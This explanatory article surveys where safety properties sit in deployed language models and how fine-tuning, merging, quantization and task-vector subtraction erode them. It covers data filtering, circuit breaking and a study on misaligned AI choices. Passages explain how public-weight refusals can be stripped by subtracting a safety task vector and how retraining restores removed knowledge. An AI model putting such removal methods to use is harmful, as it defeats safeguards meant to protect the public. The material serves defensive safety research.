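# Where to Put Safety Properties in a Layered AI System

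## The layers of a deployed model and the ways they are recombined

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and training shapes its behaviour by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it. Companies that deploy these models seldom offer the weights alone. They add written instructions, small sets of extra weights for particular tasks, and software that inspects the model's output or limits what it can do. A safety property is a feature of the finished system that makes harm less likely, such as the model declining to explain how to make a poison, or the system being unable to move money without a manager's approval. Developers can build a safety property into any of these layers. Each layer may be changed later, often by someone who does not know that a safety property relies on it, so the choice of layer depends on what the layer consists of and who can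 change it.

### One request, five layers

Suppose a wholesaler of cleaning products runs an ordering assistant. A restaurant manager asks the assistant whether it is safe to use bleach after the acid drain cleaner, and orders forty litres of the drain cleaner.

The wholesaler's software first puts a system prompt in front of the manager's question. This is ordinary text that sets the model's rules, such as "sell only to registered businesses", and it enters the model in the same stream as the question.

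The combined text then goes to the core, the model's main weights. The developer trained the core in two stages. In pretraining, the network learned to predict an enormous body of text. Post-training then taught it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model's information about acid and bleach giving off chlorine gas when mixed comes mostly from pretraining, while its habit of warning the manager about this comes mostly from post-training.

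An adapter is a small set of added weights that works inside the core rather than after it. The wholesaler trained this adapter on its catalogue and past orders. It changes the core's calculations so that the answers use the right product names and pack sizes.

A monitor checks the answer before it reaches the manager. A text monitor is a separate classifier that reads the model's inputs or outputs. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the core's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Either could stop a conversation in which a customer is trying to make chlorine on purpose. The permission check comes last and is ordinary software that blocks disallowed actions regardless of what the model outputs. The model has issued a command to order forty litres, but the manager's account has a limit of twenty, so the order fails.

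### Who can change each layer

A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, where customers send requests. If the weights are public, anyone can download a copy and run it.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who can change it on a hosted model | Who can change it when weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text | The operator; the provider may add text of its own | Whoever runs the copy |
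| Core | Billions of weights | The provider | Anyone with a copy |
| Adapter | Small added matrices | The customer, within the provider's menu; the provider can withdraw it | Anyone with a copy |
| Monitor | A separate classifier or probe | The provider for its own monitors, the operator for any others | Whoever runs the copy, who may also leave it out |
| Permission check | Ordinary code around a tool or account | Whoever controls the tool | Whoever controls the tool |

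Making the weights public affects every row except the last. Someone who downloads the core and removes everything else still has no access to the wholesaler's ordering system.

Customers can change only a few things about a hosted model. A customer who tunes Google's Gemini chooses a base model, a number of training passes and an adapter size, according to Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Google then runs the job, and in the set-up described in Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the tuned model stays on a Google endpoint. Providers can also withdraw options. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026, and its remaining customers cannot start new training jobs there from January 6, 2027. It also set November 30, 2026 as the end date for the prompts it stored for customers and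 told them to move the text into their own code.

The provider's monitors can change while the core stays the same. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version says that classifiers do the blocking and that they also stop some harmless requests. Such false alarms had already led the company to loosen this layer after a release. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85%.

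Some developers publish a model's full weights and also offer to fine-tune it on their own service. The start-up Thinking Machines does both with its model Inkling, using a service called Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* explains that Tinker launched with public models from Meta and Alibaba and trains adapters on them for many customers in parallel. Any rules Tinker sets for training apply only to customers who train their models there.

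### What an adapter adds to the weights

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed the usual kind of adapter; the name is short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first, and training adjusts only A and B. The constant α sets the strength of the addition, and dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

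A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues shrank the file needed for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions therefore take about 354 gigabytes of storage instead of 35 terabytes.

An operator can run the adapter beside the core or fold it in by computing W′ once and storing the result. Anyone who kept B and A can reverse the folding by subtracting their scaled product from W′ to recover W. The choice affects where to put safety properties because the core still runs without the adapter, so a safety property in a separate adapter file is lost if somebody forgets to load the file.

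### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave a name to the change that fine-tuning makes. Write θ for all of a model's weights as one long list. The task vector is

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

and anyone can apply it to a model of the same architecture as θ(new) = θ + λτ, where λ is a scaling factor. Adding τ to the starting weights with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. For a LoRA adapter, τ is simply (α/r)·BA in the matrices that the adapter touches and zero everywhere else.

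The contents of a task vector depend on which weights it is measured from. Suppose a company takes a core that has already had its refusal training and tunes it on legal documents. The task vector measured from that core contains the legal training and any damage it did to refusals. The one measured from the raw pretrained weights also contains the refusal training. The two vectors have different effects on a third model, but a file labelled "legal task vector" could contain either.

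### The ways of recombining layers

Recombination covers any later change to the layers. The simplest is further fine-tuning, in which somebody continues training the model on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA adjusts only a subset. According to Google's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, customers can choose either method for public-weight models such as Llama 3.1. Both methods reward performance on the new data, so nothing in the process preserves the safety behaviour unless those data include examples of it.

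Stacking means running two or more adapters on one core at once. The simplest form adds their products, giving W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the adapters' scaling factors. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that mix several LoRA adapters so that one core generalises across tasks. *Palette* (2026), a framework for relaxing a model's refusals for authorised users one subject area at a time, uses stacking to avoid training an adapter for every combination of areas. Ten areas allow 1,023 combinations, so it adds single-area adapters together as needed. Its training pushes each adapter's effect towards zero outside its own area. Ordinary task adapters are not trained this way, and two that work well alone may perform poorly when combined. Adding the B matrices and the A matrices separately before multiplying also causes problems,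 because it introduces the untrained cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁.

Merging combines several models into a single set of weights. Linear merging takes a weighted average, θ(merged) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …, where the coefficients add up to one. When all the models started from the same weights, this equals the starting weights plus each task vector multiplied by its coefficient. If only one of three models had safety training, averaging them equally therefore shrinks that training's weight changes to a third of their original size.

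According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), linear merging requires models with identical architectures and, above all, a common starting model. Two networks trained from scratch may compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging their weights mixes units that do unrelated jobs. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the possible increase in the merged model's error over the mean error of its two parents grows with the square of the distance between the parents' weights.

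Adding task vectors removes the requirement that the coefficients sum to one. The merged model is θ(start) + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …), so every change can be applied at full strength, but the model moves further from the starting weights. Subtracting a task vector, θ − λτ, pushes the model away from what the fine-tuning taught.

Two refinements address interference between task vectors. TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam et al., 2023), keeps only the largest changes in each vector (the top 20% by default), determines for each weight whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu et al., 2023), sets a random share p of each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 one change in ten remains, ten times as large. Neither method accounts for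 which changes carry a safety property.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, to save memory. It rounds every weight to the nearest value that the coarser scale allows. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002. Coarse rounding can therefore erase an individual change, although errors across many weights partly cancel.

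Replacing the core is the most drastic recombination, and on a hosted model the customer may have no say in it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but may give less for safety or compliance reasons, and the fine-tuned versions shut down together with the base. GPT-5, for example, is scheduled to shut down on December 11, 2026. An adapter cannot simply be moved to a new core, because its matrices are corrections to one particular W. For Apple's on-device model, *Foundation Models adapter training* tells developers to train a separate adapter, of about 160 megabytes, for each version of the toolkit, since each version matches particular releases of the operating system. In the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked for the toolkit for version 27 and learned that adapter support had ended. Developers who had put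 a safety property in such an adapter would have had to move it to another layer. System prompts, text monitors and permission checks can be carried over to a new core, but the new core may follow the old prompt differently, and an activation probe needs retraining because the activations it read no longer exist.

### Four kinds of safety property

Whether a safety property survives a change depends on the kind of property as well as on the layer. A knowledge property is the absence of dangerous knowledge. For example, if the core never learned how to make a pathogen more transmissible, a clever prompt can't draw that knowledge out. A disposition is what the model tends to do with what it knows. The wholesaler's assistant, for example, has the chemistry of chlorine gas in its weights and answers with a warning.

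The ability to recognise harm is separate from both. A customer may ask which two products, left open in a sealed cellar, would get rid of rats by morning. Either the core or a monitor has to recognise this as a request for poison gas. A model that loses this ability can still refuse every blunt request. If it keeps the ability but loses the disposition to refuse, it would label the cellar question as dangerous if asked to classify it, but answer it anyway. A test that only counts refusals cannot distinguish between these two failures.

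Some rules apply to only one deployment. A wholesaler's rule to sell only to registered businesses, for example, would be wrong for a supermarket that licenses the same core a month later. It would be a defect if such a rule remained in the core after its deployment ended.

### Measuring survival

Retention is the share of a behaviour, measured above its floor, that remains after a change:

retention = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

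The floor is what the system would score if nobody had installed the property. Suppose a core refuses 10% of a set of 200 harmful requests before safety training and 90% afterwards. An operator merges it with a coding model, and the result refuses 50%. Retention is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 50%. Dividing 50 by 90 would give 56%, but that figure includes refusals that would have happened without safety training. A merged model that refused 5% would have a retention of about −6%, meaning it refused fewer requests than the core did before safety training.

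For a knowledge property, the score has to be based on wrong answers rather than right ones, because wrong answers indicate success. If the untreated core gets 30% of a dangerous-biology exam wrong, the treated core 72%, and the treated core after further fine-tuning 51%, retention is (51 − 30) / (72 − 30), again 50%.

Subtracting the floor makes a practical difference. Ilharco and colleagues scored their merged image classifiers by dividing each accuracy by that of the specialised model, without subtracting a floor. This gave 98.9% on average for pairs of tasks and 91.2% for the best combination of all eight. Before any fine-tuning, the largest model they tested already averaged 64.8% on those tasks, against 94.0% for the specialised versions. A merged version at 91.2% of the specialised accuracy would score about 86%, which is about 72% retention after subtracting the floor.

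Retention is also hard to measure precisely when the property was weak to begin with. With 200 requests, a measured refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, or roughly nine points of retention in the example above. If safety training had raised refusals only from 10% to 20%, a margin of five points on the final score would mean a margin of 50 points of retention either way.

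### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Much of the loss in recombination is unintended. In merging, Yadav and colleagues traced it to two kinds of interference. A weight change that is very important to one model may be averaged with incidental changes in the others, which shrinks it. Training may also have moved the same weight in opposite directions in two models. For example, if safety training raised a weight by 0.001 and training on code lowered it by 0.001, averaging returns it to its original value. An operator who merged the two to get a safe coding model would have no reason to check that weight.

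Subtracting a task vector can remove a chosen behaviour precisely. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while a standard measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text rose only slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9 (lower is better). The arithmetic would be the same for removing a useful behaviour. Someone who has a public core from before and after its safety training can compute the difference and try subtracting it from any model descended from that core, hoping to remove the descendant's refusals but keep its skills.

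Some deliberate removals of safeguards are legitimate. *Palette* is designed to lift refusals for people authorized to see the answers, and Anthropic gives vetted laboratories a model with fewer blocks. In these cases, the safeguard's owner decides how much of it to remove. When weights are public, anyone with a copy can make that decision. High retention after routine merges is then weak reassurance, because a person who wants the safeguard gone will pick a change that removes it.

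## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the pretrained core

The most direct way to keep dangerous knowledge out of the core is to remove the dangerous text from the pretraining data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such measures uniquely durable, because a later user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never had. But the user can still teach the model the missing material, so filtering experiments measure how much further training that takes.

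### From blocklist to classifier to core

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without certain kinds of biology. They targeted "proxy" knowledge, which consists of published facts about viruses and laboratory methods that are harmless themselves but close to what a weapons programme would use. They did not work with real weapons instructions. A public multiple-choice exam, WMDP-Bio, measures this proxy knowledge.

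The team first built a blocklist. A language model read 15,231 papers on the target subjects and extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing, then checked each term a second time. The team kept a term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a biology collection, which left 6,178 terms.

A plain text search then scanned the 410 million documents in the pretraining set. About 92% of them contained fewer than two blocked terms and stayed in without further checks. This step takes little compute because it uses no neural network.

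The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples. Training on research papers alone would have prepared the classifier poorly for web text, so the team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 web documents labelled by machine. The classifier reads long documents in chunks. If any chunk scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, the team removed the whole document.

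The blocklist would remove far too much without the classifier. In a test that included web pages, it caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. It contains terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", and an undergraduate course's web page could easily use both.

O'Brien and colleagues trained cores on both versions. They removed everything the blocklist flagged for one core and used the classifier on some or all of the text for others. They trained each core on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the last 50 billion of which were richer in science and instructions. In the filtered runs, they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the total the same. One run took about five days on 128 graphics processors.

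### What the filter cost and what it removed

The full two-stage pipeline added 0.83% to the computation of a training run. Filtering hardly changed the core's general ability. Its average score on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the blocklist alone, and 57.4% with the classifier at both stages. Each version was trained only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

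The measured effect of filtering on the target knowledge depends on the test format. Test-taking tricks raise scores on multiple-choice exams. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered core scored 43.0% and the blocklist-filtered core 35.4%, so filtering removed about 42% of the score above chance. In a stricter format, where the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives, filtering lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is chance level. The filtered core's above-chance score on the multiple-choice version may come from leftover knowledge, general biology, or tricks that still work on the reduced exam.

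### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues first tested durability by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target subjects, as a harmless customer might. The filtered cores' scores on the target exam did not change.

They ran the same test on unfiltered cores with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining. It trains LoRA adapters so that hazardous text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking had matched filtering, and it had done slightly better on the multiple-choice exam. Fine-tuning on the Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective.

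The second test retrained the models on the target papers themselves, for 10,000 steps (rounds of weight adjustment) and 305 million tokens. Models with filtered cores resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking. Earlier researchers had consistently undone post-training safeguards within several hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues estimated that filtering was more than ten times as resistant.

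The difference in cost is small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand extra steps would add little to the cost. They expect the obstacle to be the data, and point out that the WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make. A token count therefore mainly measures how much suitable text someone would have to find or write.

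Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which predict the building blocks of a protein much as other models predict words. Their training sequences are freely available from public databases. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out different sets of viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it about the same for other proteins. About three quarters of the damage to sequence prediction in one of the largest models came from a single family, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on other viral families.

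Retraining on the withheld sequences restored the lost performance at every model size, for less than $80 even at 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. For now, their result suggests a developer should ask who has the removed data before relying on a filter.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to either delete a whole page because of one dangerous paragraph or leave that paragraph in to keep the rest of the page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security.

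The study tested two ways of handling the flagged tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, which keeps them out of the input entirely but makes the surrounding sentence harder to follow.

Removal worked better. At 1.8 billion parameters, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one thirtieth of the computation. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and did slightly worse in biology but not noticeably worse in other subjects. The effect grew with model size across the whole range tested, starting at 61 million parameters.

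Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining by pushing the model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction. Undoing token removal took 13 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, and undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as much.

Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. In larger models, setting a poor classifier to flag more text made up for its errors, but also somewhat weakened the other things the model learned.

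### Giving the knowledge a removable place

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design in response to label errors. It criticises the filter in *Deep Ignorance* for its 44% precision and for discarding over 8% of the training data. Those figures describe the blocklist alone, and the classifier is meant to improve on them, but a developer still has to choose between losing useful text and leaving some dangerous text in.

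Their method keeps the dangerous text and reserves a small part of the network for it. Text labelled as dangerous can adjust only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled dangerous text also tends to adjust these weights, so a missed document does less harm. In one test, the team tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Ordinary filtering quickly became less effective when even a few Spanish stories escaped it, while the reserved weights remained more effective. On Wikipedia, with biology as the target, the method slowed general learning by 6%.

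In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put each sensitive subject in its own small module, which the provider can switch on or off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as training a separate model on filtered data, so one training run could replace five. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the method still closely matched filtering, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subject widened as the models grew. The durability test used only about half a million tokens.

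A hosted provider could use such modules to give vetted laboratories a model with virology knowledge and give everyone else the core without it. A developer publishing the weights would have to leave out the sensitive module, since anyone who had it could switch it back on.

### Suppressing the knowledge during pretraining

A model trained on filtered text still learns some of the unwanted subject, because related pages remain. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which also targets medicine, uses the deleted documents to counteract this. A classifier ranks web pages by medical content, and the method removes the most medical ones, which make up 20% of all tokens. Pretraining runs normally on the rest, except that after every 50 steps the method inserts one suppression step on documents from the most medical 5%.

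In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(θ; kept text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ; deleted medical text)

Here θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η sets the step size, and c makes suppression steps larger than ordinary ones. The first line subtracts the gradient, which makes the model better at predicting the kept text, and the second adds it, which makes the model worse at predicting the medical text.

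Training software also smooths its steps with running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi found that the two kinds of step need separate averages. In a small model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.6 when both kinds of step shared averages, compared with 0.57 when the averages were separate. Sharing also made medicine look far more suppressed, but nearly all of the extra suppression vanished in the first few steps of retraining.

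To measure durability, Glarou and Jaggi retrained each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.03 billion parameters, a model with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding RMU raised this to 0.15 million, and token filtering on its own took 0.23 million. The model with suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. This ratio was only three at 113 million parameters and grew at each larger size.

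Suppression also hurt performance on neighbouring subjects. On biology questions, it raised the loss on the correct answers by 0.59 relative to the unfiltered model, compared with 0.44 for document filtering and 1.01 for token filtering. On general questions, it raised the loss by 0.16, compared with 0.03 for document filtering.

The 2.09 million tokens are only about one ten-thousandth of what the model read in pretraining, and retraining eventually overcame every method tested. When retraining continued past the stopping point and the test was medical questions instead of PubMed text, token filtering caught up with suppression by the end. Nobody has yet combined the two or tried DETER on knowledge that is actually hazardous.

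### Why the token counts do not line up

The 2.09 million figure and the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the first safeguard is much weaker. O'Brien and colleagues fixed the length of their run in advance and tracked exam scores, so 305 million is where the test ended. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting as soon as the model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text. A model can probably improve at that quickly by picking up the style of research papers, before it can answer many medical questions. The models also differ nearly sevenfold in size, and medicine is a much broader subject than the biology in WMDP-Bio.

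| Study | Model size | Knowledge removed | When the count stopped | Tokens for the filtered model | Tokens for another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology close to weapons work | At a length fixed in advance | 305 million, the full test | Not counted the same way |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology in Wikipedia | At the unfiltered model's loss on biology | 85–92 million | 13 million (RMU) |
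| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | At the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | 0.10 million | 2.09 million (DETER) |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | Viral proteins | At the unfiltered model's performance | Up to 1.4 billion | None tested |

Results vary widely even between studies with similar stopping rules. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed roughly 900 times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's, although they were a quarter of the size. This gap does not show that biology is 900 times harder to relearn than medicine. The protein models needed the most tokens in the table, but restoring them still cost less than $80.

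Ratios within one study are more informative, but they also transfer poorly between studies. Undoing token removal took about nine times as much retraining as undoing document filtering in Rathi and Radford's largest model, but only about twice as much in Glarou and Jaggi's. To interpret a durability figure in a model's documentation, a buyer needs to know the stopping rule, the retraining data and an unfiltered model's score on the same test.

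### Knowledge supplied in context

The tests so far required the models to answer from memory. O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered cores did well. Filtering had removed facts from the weights, but the cores could still use those facts when the prompt contained them.

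This limits what filtering can do in any system that searches the web or company files, or accepts uploads. Adding circuit breaking helped in part. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Harmless fine-tuning also weakens circuit breaking, so an operator who adapts such a core to a new task may lose the protection against supplied documents, even if the core still lacks the filtered knowledge.

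How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the document could read it without the model, which limits how much the model helps. But they wrote their test questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the results do not show how much a filtered core could help someone with a document they cannot understand. Rathi and Radford add that an advanced model working in an unfamiliar subject would have to reason about it at length, which would give a monitor more text to examine.

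A provider that hosts the model can also make use of this limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge in a database that the model may consult only for trusted users. The safety property then depends on two layers, the filtered core and the database's permission check, and a mistake in the permission check undoes the protection from filtering. When the weights are public, users can give the model any documents they like.

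### Why filtering may suit knowledge and not dispositions

Removing knowledge also prevents its good uses. If a filter had removed everything about chlorine gas, the cleaning wholesaler's assistant could not have warned the restaurant manager about mixing bleach and acid. A developer may therefore prefer to keep the knowledge and shape the model's disposition. Could filtering do that too, for example by deleting toxic text or examples of people helping with crimes?

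O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data cannot remove harmful tendencies the way it can remove dangerous knowledge. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model without those documents has little to reconstruct it from. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise information, and a model can pick up the tendency from all kinds of text. It may even need to see some harmful text to learn to avoid producing it. Earlier studies by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues found that filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes left safety-trained models easier to manipulate with prompts.

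To test the idea, O'Brien and colleagues measured how often two of the Maini team's 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests. One model had been trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking, which had held up poorly in the biology experiments, was effective here.

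This supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The biology cores and the Maini models differ in size, training data, filter and scoring, and any of these could explain part of the contrast. A cleaner experiment would filter a body of knowledge out of one core and a disposition out of an otherwise identical core, then retrain both in the same way.

A later review, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), concludes that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, while filtering for toxicity or refusal does not. It shares its first two authors with *Deep Ignorance*, so it is not an independent check. The review also reports that filtering failed for some niche scientific topics. Knowledge of these topics is very precise, so precision alone cannot be what makes filtering work. The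 breadth of the removed field may also matter, perhaps because a model can work out a narrow topic from related ones. One attempt at filtering for OpenAI's public model gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their filters to show why. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity, where the two share most of their knowledge.

A filtered core can still learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford gave their models the same refusal training on medical questions. The model filtered by token removal refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford explain that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a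 passage is toxic.

The same models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A core that was never trained on a subject can learn to refuse all questions about it, but has little basis for refusing only the dangerous ones. To make that distinction, an operator needs a monitor or a core trained on the subject.

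## Training safe behaviour into the core

A core that contains knowledge of a dangerous subject needs a disposition for handling requests about it, which developers usually teach in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that score well. These stages usually involve far less text than pretraining, and customers fine-tune the model that results from them. Some researchers therefore teach safe behaviour during pretraining as well, hoping it will last longer.

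### Rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests three interventions that Maini and colleagues developed. All three keep harmful web text in some form instead of deleting it.

One intervention uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite harmful pages so that they keep the useful facts and explain why acting on them would be dangerous. A page about making chlorine gas at home might become one about how the gas injures people and which cleaning products to keep apart.

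Another method turns the most harmful pages into short conversations in which a user asks for help with something harmful and the assistant declines, explains why and sometimes offers a safe alternative. These conversations go into the pretraining corpus, so the model trains on refusals long before post-training.

The last intervention inserts a warning tag at random points in harmful text, with a 5% chance at each position. The model learns to predict the tag like any other word, so the probability it gives the tag becomes a rough measure of how harmful the text is. When the model answers, a search method called SafeBeam develops ten candidate answers in parallel and drops the half in which the tag is most likely to come next.

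The core's weights encode the link between the tag and harmful text, but the search runs in the serving software, so anyone running a public copy of the model can skip the search.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Some models received the interventions from the start. Others started with only safe text and switched to a corpus with the interventions 20% or 60% of the way through training. A control group received only safe text throughout. The team ran these schedules both with and without the warning tags.

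They tested the models straight after pretraining, after standard post-training that included safety examples, and after one pass of harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

The best time to start the interventions depended on the decoding method, the procedure for choosing each next token. Ordinary sampling picks at random among the ten most probable tokens. With this method, models whose interventions started at 20% or 60% were the safest before the mathematics fine-tuning, and models trained only on safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining. The differences between schedules were clearest after the mathematics fine-tuning, when starting at about 20% was best and 0% also did well. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best in all three tests.

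Sam and colleagues suggest reasons for this difference but did not test them directly. Under ordinary sampling, safety depends on the model's own dispositions. A model trained on the safety text too early may learn only shallow cues, but if it first learns language and general facts, it may connect the text to concepts it already has. SafeBeam depends on how accurately the model predicts the tag, and starting at 0% of training gives it the most practice. Consistent with this, an activation probe on the final layer separated safe from harmful text best when the tags were present from the start.

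The best start for SafeBeam depended on the attack. When the team searched for strings of characters that would push each model into complying, SafeBeam held up much better with starts at 20% or 60% than at 0%. With ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference in this test. A developer choosing a schedule would therefore need to know how operators will decode answers and which attacks they expect.

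An earlier start also means more safety text, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from amount. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which suggests that timing has an effect of its own. However, chance may explain some of the unevenness, because they calculated their error ranges by sampling answers repeatedly, not by repeating the pretraining. The interventions did little harm to general ability. Average scores on seven general tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the models that started at 0% scored highest.

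### Changing how the corpus portrays AI

Safe behaviour involves more than refusing harmful requests. When a model acts on its own, it also matters whether it deceives people or resists being shut down, tendencies that researchers call misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model learns these tendencies from the text about AI in its training data, from science fiction to safety research.

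The researchers compared four cores of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens came from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses higher-quality text. The first core was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, a blocklist removed most text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and film summaries, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems took the harmful option in one core's documents, while in the other's they took the safe option and gave their reasons.

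The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Tice and colleagues based their synthetic documents on 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each core chose the misaligned action on those 2,671. The last three columns show the rates after identical post-training, under different system prompts.

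| Text about AI in the corpus | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "You are an AI assistant" | After, prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful AI added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

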